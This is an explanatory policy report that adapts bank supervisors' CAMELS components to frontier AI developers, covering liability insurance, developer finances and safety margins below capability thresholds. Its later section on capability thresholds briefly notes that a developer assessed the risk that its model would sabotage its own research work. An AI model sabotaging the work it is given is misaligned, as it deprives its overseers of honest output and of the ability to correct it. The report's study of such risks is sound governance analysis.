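# Capital, asset quality, liquidity and market sensitivity: applying bank rating components to frontier AI developers

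## How bank supervisors rate capital, assets, liquidity and market sensitivity

US supervisors use the CAMELS system to rate the condition of banks. The letters stand for capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners score each component from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), then give the bank a composite score on the same scale. This report applies capital, asset quality, liquidity and market sensitivity to frontier AI developers, which are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Together, these four components describe how much trouble a bank could survive at a given time. The report leaves out management and earnings because they describe how well people run a bank and how it makes money.

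Several writers on AI policy want governments to supervise frontier AI developers roughly as they supervise banks, but no authority rates the developers on anything like the CAMELS components. A supervisor who wanted to do so would have to decide what corresponds to capital or liquidity at a company whose worst failures may have little to do with money. That requires a fairly exact understanding of what capital and liquidity do at a bank.

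### What examiners do

Large banks send examiners daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and supervisory staff spend most of their time reading them, according to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Examiners can also demand almost any internal document, attend meetings and question staff. How closely they watch a bank depends on its size. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Examiners have far less contact with small banks, and in September 2026 the agencies made more small banks eligible for an examination only every 18 months, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026).

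Bank examiners score institutions under the Uniform Financial Institutions Rating System, known as CAMELS. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which federal agencies and state supervisors agree on common standards, adopted the system in 1979 with five components and added a sixth, sensitivity to market risk, in 1996. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026) explains that supervisors now apply it to more than 8,500 institutions and keep the scores highly confidential. A bank's directors and senior managers learn its scores, but the public does not. Poor scores can still limit a bank's growth, because its composite and management scores help determine whether it legally counts as "well managed", and a bank without that status may need permission before it expands into certain activities.

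Under the FFIEC's *Uniform Financial Institutions Rating System* (1996), examiners may give some components more weight than others, depending on the bank's situation, so the composite rating is not an average of the component ratings. A single fact can also affect several ratings. Many bad loans, for example, lower the ratings for both asset quality and capital, because the losses come out of the owners' money. When bankers raised this overlap in 1996, the FFIEC answered that it was a balanced assessment, not double counting.

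Bankers similarly objected that the sixth component was unnecessary because examiners already considered market risk under the other five. The council agreed that examiners did so, but wanted a separate score to help identify a bank's specific problems. A bank with weak earnings and poor liquidity might also have a large, badly managed exposure to interest rates, which its scores under the old system would not have shown separately.

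### The 2026 revision

On December 4, 2026 the FFIEC (2026) announced the first comprehensive revision of the rating system in 30 years. The final version keeps the six components and the basic structure, but ties the scores more closely to what materially affects a bank's financial condition and risk profile. The council can only recommend the revision, so each agency must still adopt it. In 1996 the Federal Reserve (1996) adopted the previous revision within a week of the council's notice. This time the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, expects to issue its own proposal shortly, and its examiners will apply the old system until it has finished, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

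The wording that the FFIEC put out for comment in May already showed the direction of the change. A bank would generally get a management score of 3 or worse for poor risk management only if it resulted in "material financial risk", with exceptions such as unreliable reporting or serious breaches of law. In the other five components, the council proposed to replace broad language about management's ability to identify, measure, monitor and control risks with narrower factors. For liquidity, examiners would look at how well the bank forecasts its cash flows and plans for a funding shortfall. Some of this is happening anyway. In August the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) told their examiners to concentrate on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*).

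The narrowing makes the components easier to borrow, because it leaves capital, asset quality, liquidity and market sensitivity closer to plain measures of a bank's condition, with less of the management score mixed into each. But the council left its central term, "material financial risk", loosely defined. *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* (Campbell, 2026) reports that banks, credit unions and supervisors all objected that the term's legal ambiguity would cause trouble later. If people with long records of loan losses cannot agree on what counts as material, the word will be even harder to apply to AI, where the losses that matter most have not happened yet. The council also conceded that managers may neglect practices that no longer affect their score.

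### What the four components measure

The definitions below follow the 1996 text, with the May 2026 wording where it adds something.

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners and takes losses before depositors and other creditors do. To rate capital adequacy, examiners ask whether the bank holds an amount "commensurate with the nature and extent of risks" it runs. Under the May wording, the stated purpose of capital is to absorb unexpected losses. Because examiners judge capital against the bank's own risks, a bank can exceed every legally required ratio and still score only a 3.

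Asset quality is the amount of existing and potential credit risk in what the bank owns, mostly the risk that borrowers will not repay. Examiners include commitments not yet on the balance sheet, such as unused credit lines. They look at how carefully the bank lends, how many loans have gone bad and whether that number is rising or falling, whether the bank lends too much to one kind of borrower, and whether it has set aside enough for the losses it expects.

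To rate liquidity, examiners compare the money a bank has or could raise with the money it may have to pay out, and judge whether it could meet its obligations when they fall due without selling assets at a heavy loss. They mark a bank down for relying on funding that may disappear under stress. The May wording adds that a bank's contingency plan should include "operationalized and confirmed access to reliable funds providers", so a list of contacts would not be enough.

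The fourth component, sensitivity to market risk, measures how much changes in interest rates, exchange rates or other market prices can reduce a bank's earnings or the economic value of its capital. Most banks do little trading, so their exposure comes mainly from the effect of interest rates on ordinary loans and deposits. Examiners compare this exposure with the capital and earnings available to absorb losses, so an exposure that is harmless at one bank can be dangerous at another.

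### A toy bank under three shocks

A hypothetical bank has 90 in loans and 10 in cash. It funds these assets with 92 in deposits and 8 in equity (the owners' capital).

The main capital ratios compare capital with risk-weighted assets. To get these, the bank multiplies each asset by a factor for its riskiness and adds up the results. With loans weighted at 100% and cash at zero:

risk-weighted assets = (100% × 90) + (0% × 10) = 90

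capital ratio = 8 ÷ 90 = 8.9%

Because of the risk weights, a bank can raise its ratio without adding equity. If borrowers repaid loans worth 20 and the bank kept the money as cash, its equity would still be 8, but its risk-weighted assets would fall to 70 and its ratio would rise to 11.4%. The leverage ratio is a cruder measure that divides equity by all assets, regardless of risk, and it would be 8% in both cases. American Banker's *Regulators reduce leverage ratio for community banks* describes how regulators let small banks use a leverage ratio instead of the risk-based calculation. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported that regulators lowered the required level to 8% starting in July 2026, so the toy bank's 8% is about what a real small lender might hold.

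Suppose that borrowers default and the bank loses 3 on its loans. Loans fall to 87 and equity to 5, and the ratio drops to 5.7%. Equity absorbs the loss, so depositors lose nothing. The bank still has 97 in assets against the 92 it owes them, and it could lose another 5 before depositors or their insurer had to pay. The asset quality rating should have reflected the risk of this loss beforehand, because the capital ratio stays at 8.9% until someone recognizes the bad loans, whether the bank is about to lose 3 or nothing.

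Suppose instead that the bank is back in its original position and depositors withdraw 15. The bank pays out its 10 in cash and must sell loans to raise the other 5. Buyers who know it is in a hurry pay only 80 cents on the dollar, so it has to sell 6.25 of loans and loses 1.25 of equity. The capital ratio falls only slightly, to 8.1%, because the bank now has fewer loans as well as less equity. But it has no cash left, so if depositors withdraw another 15, it must sell 18.75 of loans at the same discount and lose 3.75, three times the first loss.

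For the last shock, go back to the start once more and let interest rates rise by two percentage points. The bank's loans pay a fixed rate, and they have a duration of four years. Duration measures how strongly the value of a loan responds to interest rates, and to a first approximation the loss is duration times the change in rates times the value of the loans:

4 × 0.02 × 90 = 7.2

The loans have lost value, even though no borrower has missed a payment, because a buyer could now make new loans that pay two points more. If the value of the deposits stays the same, the bank's economic equity falls from 8 to 0.8. Its published accounts may not show this loss, since banks generally record loans at close to their original value if they intend to keep them. The loss becomes visible when depositors withdraw their money and the bank has to sell assets to repay them, which is roughly how Silicon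 Valley Bank failed in 2023.

| | Cash | Loans | Deposits | Equity | Capital ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 90 | 92 | 8 | 8.9% |
| Loan loss of 3 | 10 | 87 | 92 | 5 | 5.7% |
| Withdrawals of 15 | 0 | 83.75 | 77 | 6.75 | 8.1% |
| Rates up two points (economic value) | 10 | 82.8 | 92 | 0.8 | 1.0% |

The capital ratio alone showed how much loss the bank could absorb, but very little about the losses it would face. A bank with the same 8.9% ratio and floating-rate loans would have been almost unaffected by the rise in rates.

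### Frontier AI developers and the case for supervising them

Frontier AI developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early and influential paper, applied the term "frontier AI" to highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. It gave three reasons why such models are hard to regulate: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, it is hard to stop people from misusing a deployed model, and it is hard to keep the abilities from spreading.

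Developers have responded to these risks with safety frameworks, published documents in which each company sets out how it will handle them. Most frameworks use capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, named in advance, at which the developer says stronger safeguards are needed. One example is the ability to give a person with basic training real help toward a biological weapon. The company tests its models during development, and if one reaches the threshold, the company is supposed to have the stronger safeguards in place before going further.

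The first such framework was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. Ayobami (2025) complained in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that companies have since both written and enforced the rules. They can also loosen the rules. Anthropic has since given up a safety guarantee for new model releases, according to *Adapting financial regulation's institutional model*, a forum post that attributes this to competition between the labs. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish frameworks since January 2026, but companies still choose their own thresholds.

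A firm-level rating makes sense only if the firm is the right thing to oversee. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that it is, and that statutes should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills makes the fullest argument for treating those developers as bank supervisors treat banks. Wills defines supervision as the power to gather non-public information from a company, combined with discretion over what to do about it. A legislature would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Supervisors would start with regular reports and spread good practice from one company to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or,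 in extreme cases, revoke a license. They would also see models that a developer uses only inside the company.

Wills prefers this to fixed rules because officials do not yet know which rules they would want, and supervision lets them learn before they commit. But supervision also gives officials discretion, which they can use arbitrarily, or too gently if they come to identify with the industry or hope to work in it. Their access to company secrets would also make them a target for hackers. Wills's full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore argues that governments should supervise only where no other kind of regulation would work and the goal outweighs the dangers of discretion. Wills thinks frontier AI meets both conditions.

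Others have also looked to finance for ways to oversee AI. Two Wharton professors called bank supervision the best framework for overseeing the most advanced AI labs, in an article known here only through quotations in a hostile blog post, *Experts Everywhere* (2026). An alternative model from finance is FINRA, a private body that regulates US securities firms under federal oversight. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, proposes a similar body for AI and lists Google, its AI chief Demis Hassabis and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among those who want one.

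The obvious objection is that banks can fail under supervision. Three large banks did so in the spring of 2023, and Tarullo (2026) takes those failures as a starting point in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*. *Experts Everywhere* blames regulators for missing the banks' elementary mistake of borrowing short and lending long. The toy bank makes the same mistake, which costs it 7.2 out of 8. Yet CAMELS had included a component for this exposure since 1996. A rating system can have the right component and still fail if examiners score it badly or act on it too late.

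Another difficulty is that finance has widely accepted measures of risk, whereas frontier AI, as *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* concedes, has no agreed way to measure whether a model is safe. The essay treats this as a reason to prefer flexible supervision to fixed rules, which seems right. But it also weakens the case for scored ratings. An examiner can question a company's staff without an agreed metric, but a score is of little use if nobody can tell a 2 from a 3.

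### When a counterpart is a good one

It is easy to find something at an AI company that resembles capital, and the resemblance may be worth nothing. A stricter test comes from what the toy bank's equity and cash actually did. No regulator has adopted it for AI. A candidate fits a component if it meets four conditions:

1. It does the same job as the bank component.
2. Someone can measure it, well enough to tell a strong developer from a weak one.
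3. It runs down under stress.
4. The developer can rebuild it afterwards.

Equity easily passes the test. It absorbed the loan loss that would otherwise have fallen on depositors, it can be measured, it fell from 8 to 5, and the bank can restore it by keeping profits or selling new shares. Cash also passes. The bank used it to meet withdrawals, it fell from 10 to zero, and it would build up again as borrowers repaid their loans.

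The test must be applied a little more loosely to asset quality and market sensitivity, which are conditions of the bank rather than stocks. Asset quality declines when more borrowers fall behind, and a bank repairs it by collecting what it can, writing off the rest and lending more carefully. For market sensitivity, a shock uses up the margin between the bank's exposure and the equity available to absorb losses. The bank can restore that margin by raising capital, hedging or making loans that reprice sooner.

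Many useful safeguards cannot absorb losses. A bank's written lending policy may prevent many losses, and examiners read it, but the bank cannot use it to pay depositors, and defaults do not deplete it. Similarly, a developer can follow, break or rewrite its published safety framework, but the framework absorbs none of the harm when something goes wrong.

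## What an AI developer's own money and insurance can cover

The most literal way to apply capital and liquidity to an AI developer is to treat them as money. A developer has equity and cash like any other company, and it may have to pay if its models harm people. Equity and cash cover modest losses well enough. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic had to cover the rest with its own money, much as the toy bank's equity absorbed its bad loans.

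But a bank's own losses cannot exceed its assets. The toy bank had 100 in loans and cash, so its equity of 8 could cover a meaningful part of the worst possible loss. The harm a model could do is not limited by the size of its developer's balance sheet.

### Where the money could come from

Losses come out of a developer's equity first, so its owners have a reason to prevent them, at least until the equity runs out. A government could copy bank capital rules and require developers to hold more equity as their models become riskier.

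Liability insurance transfers the loss to an insurer. It adds to the money available for victims, but it can also make the developer less careful, which economists call moral hazard. Insurers counter this by leaving part of each loss with the customer, charging careless customers more, inspecting them and refusing to cover the worst. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) examines when these measures outweigh the moral hazard. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the paper.) How well they work depends a lot on the insurer. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers only the nuclear power industry, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and bases its premiums partly on the results.

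A law can also make insurance compulsory, which brings in companies that would rather go uninsured. Or companies can pool their money in a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Each member pays for the others' carelessness, so each has a reason to watch the others. Trout finds that nearly all the prominent cases of insurers making an industry safer involve mutuals. A fund that charges everyone the same rate can compensate victims, but it doesn't make the industry safer. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, for example, gets most of its income from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil, so a careful company pays as much per barrel as a careless one.

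### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it has too little money to pay for the harm it causes. Take a toy developer with $50 billion in assets and no debts, whose models could cause an accident costing $1 trillion. Whatever a court awards, the victims can collect at most:

50 ÷ 1,000 = 5%

The other 95% falls on the public, so a developer that looks only at its own costs will spend too little on prevention. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of the accident from 1% to 0.5%:

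benefit to society = 0.5% × $1,000 billion = $5 billion a year

benefit to the developer = 0.5% × $50 billion = $0.25 billion a year

The safeguard is worth five times its price, yet the developer would be $750 million a year worse off for buying it.

Insurance helps less than one might hope. Trout puts the most that any one company can buy at about $20 billion.

| Cost of the accident | Share the toy developer can pay alone | Share with $20 billion of insurance |
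|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 100% | 100% |
| $100 billion | 50% | 70% |
| $1 trillion | 5% | 7% |

If the insurer priced the risk accurately, the safeguard would also cut the developer's premium by 0.5% of $20 billion, or $100 million a year. That is still far too little to justify buying the safeguard. The developer would need at least $150 billion of cover before the lower premium made it worth buying. For comparison, US property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion, which has to support every other policy they write.

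The 5% is a better measure of what victims would receive than of how carefully a company behaves, because owners also stand to lose future profits and managers have reputations to protect. Trout, who had earlier treated judgment-proofness as the industry's main problem, now thinks other pressures matter at least as much. He does not think Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash, because both believe they are in a race whose winner may shape the future of humanity.

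That seems right about motives. But Trout chose $20 billion because insurers could cover most of it, without estimating how much harm AI might do. In 2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so they could easily pay $20 billion, while many start-ups could not. If an accident caused $1 trillion of harm, that difference would mostly disappear, because even these four companies' net assets would not cover it. The largest companies have market values above $1 trillion, but their shares would be unlikely to keep their price after such an accident.

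### Proposals to make developers pay more

Under current US law, victims generally have to prove that a developer was negligent. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes strict liability, which would make the developer pay for harm even if it had been careful. Weil also wants legislatures to require liability insurance for training and deploying advanced systems.

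Some harms would be too large for the developer's money and insurance to cover. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil gives the example of an accident that kills a million people. Weil would therefore use punitive damages to collect some of the money early, when a model causes a smaller harm that could have gone much worse. The court would add a sum for the larger risk. If a $100 million accident revealed a 1% chance of a trillion-dollar one, the additional damages would be about $10 billion, which the toy developer could pay.

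However, someone has to estimate that 1%, which Weil concedes in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI would be very hard. The method also needs a smaller accident to come first, and Weil acknowledges in a blog post for the institute that some dangers may give no such warning. Developers might also learn to avoid the small accidents that trigger damages without doing much to reduce the large risk. Weil would guard against this by making the damages depend heavily on how closely the two risks are correlated.

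Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a liability scheme for frontier AI developers modelled on the one for nuclear power. Developers would be strictly liable for a defined class of catastrophes, and nobody else would be liable for them. The law would cap the total liability and require insurance. Victims can collect more under a cap with insurance than under unlimited liability without it, because bankruptcy already limits what a company pays. The toy developer's victims can collect $50 billion if liability is unlimited and there is no insurance, but $70 billion if liability is capped at $70 billion and the developer must carry $20 billion of insurance.

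In a 2025 paper, Trout warns against a broad insurance mandate with limits of around $100 million. That would cover 0.01% of the toy developer's worst accident. The largest companies could also meet the mandate through captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent, so no outsider would check the companies' work. Trout would instead require high limits only for catastrophic risks, bar captives, and encourage a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the few leading developers.

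None of these schemes works without legal liability. Weil and Arnold (2025) make this point in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* against the idea that insurance alone would make AI companies bear their costs. A liability insurer pays what its customer legally owes, so a developer that owes nothing has little to insure. Under negligence law, courts tend to judge a company against common industry practice, and Trout notes that a monopoly insurer could then limit its payouts by keeping that standard low.

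Legislators have taken up parts of this agenda. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that the attorney general could have sought damages from a developer whose lack of reasonable care caused such harm. The bill's two main parts, safety plans and this duty of care, did not address whether the developer would have the money to pay. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024), a report from the Institute for Law & AI, goes further, recommending compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI.

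In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout also proposes that the government insure what private insurers cannot and charge developers according to their risk. The fees could make developers more careful even if nobody made a claim. But Trout concedes that governments could not pay for an existential catastrophe either.

### Why insurers hold back

Anthropic disclosed in the registration document it filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It may also be unable to buy more coverage because, according to the company, the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could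 Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

Small accidents are easier to insure. Most business policies do not mention AI, and insurance brokers generally expect them to cover the kinds of failures seen so far, such as chatbots inventing facts. Trout finds that insurers are adding more AI exclusions as losses mount, so this coverage may not last. Existing policies also almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which rules out coverage for several of the disasters that people most fear from advanced AI.

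Insurers' caution is also rational, because they usually set prices from past losses and AI has caused no catastrophes to learn from. Trout expects them to refuse catastrophic cover or charge more than 10% of the policy limit per year, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber policies. At 10%, $20 billion of cover would cost $2 billion a year.

Trout replies that insurers have priced rare disasters before. They do fairly well with nuclear accidents, where they know roughly what to model. But the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the business closures of the COVID-19 pandemic surprised them and caused ruinous losses. Frontier AI looks more like those events. Developers release new models every few months, so even a good estimate could soon be out of date.

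### Developers' finances in late 2026

Anthropic is far richer than when Trout assessed it. In 2025 it was worth about $60 billion, and Trout thought a $20 billion liability might bankrupt it unless investors stepped in. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it had $131 billion on hand by October 2026. The company had a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but Mowshowitz explains that this came from revaluing notes as its stock rose, and that cash flow was positive by $3.9 billion. In November Anthropic raised more than $100 billion in the largest initial public offering on record.

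OpenAI is in a weaker position. It expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). It has been trying to raise $20 billion, which would last about five months at this year's rate. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reports that the original target was $30 billion and that OpenAI had raised only about $11 billion by November 6. Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026) adds that OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

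Both companies have also promised large sums for computing power. OpenAI's July presentation to investors put its computing bill at $856 billion, up from about $600 billion in February (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments at $750 billion, and Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion. So not all of Anthropic's $131 billion is available to pay for an accident.

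These commitments create a liquidity problem that a bank examiner would recognize. Some of Anthropic's contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, but its customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. Anthropic warns that missing certain payments could trigger defaults on other agreements, make its debts due early and endanger its access to computing. It also rents computing power from a direct competitor, SpaceX's xAI division, under a contract that either side can end with 90 days' notice. PitchBook (2026) estimates that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion.

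Google DeepMind and xAI belong to larger companies with other sources of income. Alphabet can support its AI unit through a bad year, but OpenAI's investors may not do the same for OpenAI.

Developers that rely on investors are also exposed to changes in market sentiment. By early December Anthropic's market value had fallen from $1.5 trillion to $1.4 trillion. According to Dina, two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to go public below the $1.25 trillion valuation it is now seeking if sentiment on AI doesn't improve quickly. A serious AI accident would probably frighten investors away from the whole industry just when the developer responsible needed to sell shares to rebuild its equity after the loss.

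### Whether weak finances make a developer less safe

The judgment-proof problem gets worse as a developer's assets shrink. If the toy developer's assets fell from $50 billion to $10 billion, it would face only 1% of the cost of a trillion-dollar accident instead of 5%, so it would have even less reason to pay for prevention.

A company that needs revenue may also find it harder to delay a release, especially if its sales depend heavily on its latest model. 虎嗅网 reports that the lukewarm reception of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 was a main reason for the company's disappointing growth, with annualized revenue flat at about $50 billion for two months. OpenAI also began showing advertisements in February, although Altman had once called them a last resort (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Advertising is not a safety matter, and the change does not prove that OpenAI would release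 a dangerous model, but it suggests that promises weaken when a company loses more than $10 billion a quarter.

But money also lets a developer race by paying for the computing power to train more capable models, and Anthropic warns that capabilities may advance faster than it can develop safety measures. A developer short of cash may have to train smaller models or train them later, which could make everyone safer for a while.

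Wealth can also allow a developer to delay its work. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that Anthropic delayed training its next model soon after its share sale. Its owners could afford to wait, and outside shareholders had little power to object. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company run by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust with no financial stake can choose most of the directors.

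Weak finances probably make a developer more reckless with its existing models, but more money helps it build more dangerous ones. When a bank holds more equity against the same loans, its depositors are safer. An AI developer can spend extra equity on a larger training run, so a supervisor could not simply give the richest company the best score.

### What money leaves uncovered

Equity and insurance are good counterparts to bank capital for losses up to tens of billions of dollars. They pay for harm, accountants can measure them, and a healthy company can replace them. But in the catastrophes that led people to propose supervising AI developers, they would cover very little of the loss, leaving the public to bear the rest. Money cannot compensate for some of that loss, such as mass deaths.

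An examiner also can't learn much from a company's accounts about what its models can do. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little on the risks to everyone else. A developer with $131 billion in the bank might have a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, or one that is far from being able to. An examiner would have to look at the models and at whatever keeps them from causing harm to find the buffer against that kind of loss.

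## Capital: the safety margin below a capability threshold

The strongest candidate for an AI developer's equivalent of bank capital is the gap between what its models can do and what would make them dangerous. If a model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, for example, nobody needs insurance against that harm. While the gap lasts, the developer can misjudge a model, or improve it faster than planned, without endangering anyone.

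Developers' capability thresholds mark the dangerous end of this distance. The safety margin is the gap between a model's estimated capability and the next threshold, minus allowances for error and growth. No developer publishes its margin as a number. The formula below is this report's own, but each of its terms has a counterpart in developers' frameworks.

### How to calculate the margin

Suppose a hypothetical developer measures its models by time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes 50% of the time. Task length is the time a skilled human would need to do the work. The developer has set a threshold at 100 hours, and its best model has a time horizon of 27 hours. That time horizon would have to increase by a factor of 3.7 to reach the threshold (100 ÷ 27).

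That overstates the distance, because someone with better prompts, better tools or a little further training might get the model to complete longer tasks than it did in the test. The developer allows for this difference, called the elicitation gap, by multiplying the test result by 1.5, which gives 40.5 hours.

The developer also won't test again for three months, and its models will keep improving in the meantime. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they will grow by a factor of 2^(3 ÷ 3.6), or about 1.78, before the next test.

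estimate at the next test = measured capability × elicitation allowance × growth until the next test

27 × 1.5 × 1.78 = 72 hours

safety margin = threshold ÷ estimate at the next test

100 ÷ 72 = 1.39

At the assumed growth rate, the models would use up the 1.39-fold margin in 1.7 months. The threshold and the elicitation allowance are invented, but the 27 hours and the doubling time match what METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported for public models in November 2026.

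Counting in months shows where the distance went. A model at 27 hours is 6.8 months of growth away from 100 hours. The elicitation allowance takes up 2.1 of those months and the wait for the next test takes up 3, which leaves 1.7. Fairly modest changes in the assumptions would use up the rest:

| Assumption | Estimate at the next test | Margin | Months left at the next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 72 hours | 1.39 | 1.7 |
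| Elicitation allowance of 2.5 | 120 hours | 0.83 | −1.0 |
| Doubling every 2 months | 115 hours | 0.87 | −0.4 |
| Six months between tests | 129 hours | 0.78 | −1.3 |

A margin below 1 means the model would pass the threshold before anyone tested it again. The elicitation allowance is the hardest of these numbers to estimate because it represents abilities that nobody has yet seen. If the developer thinks the right allowance could be anything from 1.5 to 2.5, its estimate runs from 72 to 120 hours. The model may well be below the threshold, but the developer can't rule out that it will be above.

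### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first safety framework included an explicit margin, measured in effective compute (Anthropic, 2023). Effective compute is roughly the computing power it would have taken to train an equally capable model without any improvement in training methods. The company designed its tests to give a warning before a model reached the level that worried it, and aimed for a sixfold gap in effective compute between the two. It would test again whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools.

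A model that fell just short of the warning level at one test could exceed it by at most a factor of four at the next. That would leave a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4) before the real threshold, so Anthropic could continue training while it ran the tests. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, a rate Anthropic uses as an illustration in its current policy, the full sixfold buffer would last about ten months and the remaining factor of 1.5 about two months.

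Setting a numerical margin also made warnings harder to dismiss. If a test triggered a warning before stronger safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. It could write a new test and resume training only if it found that the old test was too cautious, with a margin of more than sixfold, and that the model was not close to being dangerous. If a model had already passed the real threshold, Anthropic would lock down access to its weights and consider deleting them.

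Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024. It explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the science of testing was not mature enough to predict with confidence how large the buffer should be. It also admitted in its public log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step. Anthropic thought that this posed minimal risk while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly, but that it might need quantitative predictions later.

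The same revision raised the maximum time between full tests from three months to six, unless effective compute grew fourfold sooner. Anthropic had found that its teams were rushing to meet the deadline when they could have been improving their methods. The longer interval is reasonable if better tests shrink the elicitation gap by more than capabilities grow in the extra time. In the worked example, the longer interval reduces the margin by three months, while even a perfect test that needed no elicitation allowance would add back only 2.1 months.

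### From a number to an argument

Once the number was gone, Anthropic had to argue case by case that a model was far enough from danger. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from that May, required its models to be "sufficiently far below" the thresholds. Researchers had to test versions without safety training and assume that attackers could steal the model or get around its safeguards. They left some margin for improvements that a thief or customer might make in the months after testing, and informally forecast how models would score in the next round.

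If the company could not show that the model was below the threshold, it would act as though the model had passed it. This rule partly served the purpose of a numerical safety margin, because uncertainty counted against the company. The hypothetical developer with an estimate of 72 to 120 hours would have to strengthen its safeguards, even though its best guess was below 100 hours.

The argument became harder to make as models approached the thresholds. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. But it added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work.

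Two weeks later Anthropic removed that threshold. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which also dropped the commitment to pause, replaced two thresholds for automated AI research with one. A model would now reach the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. This was roughly the higher of the two old thresholds, so the distance to the next threshold grew although the model had not changed.

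That was probably not the main purpose. Anthropic argued that a company which stopped to build safeguards while its competitors carried on could leave the world less safe. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, gives another reason for the rewrite. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had passed a threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare it. Bankers have a similar incentive to delay recognizing bad loans. In exchange for the looser commitments, Anthropic now publishes a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months, which may give outsiders more information than a statement that a model is below a threshold.

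Anthropic has since changed the research threshold again. Under version 3.4, in force since July, either of two developments would meet it. The first is that Anthropic's models become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is that AI progress reaches double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to lead to even faster progress. Steady progress would not count, even if it would have slowed dramatically without AI tools. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It also doesn't fit the formula, because a time horizon in hours cannot be divided into a rate of progress.

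Version 3.4 does not set a size for the margin. It suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, might be sensible. A developer that set such thresholds would regain some of the old buffer, because it would have to start preparing before a model became seriously dangerous.

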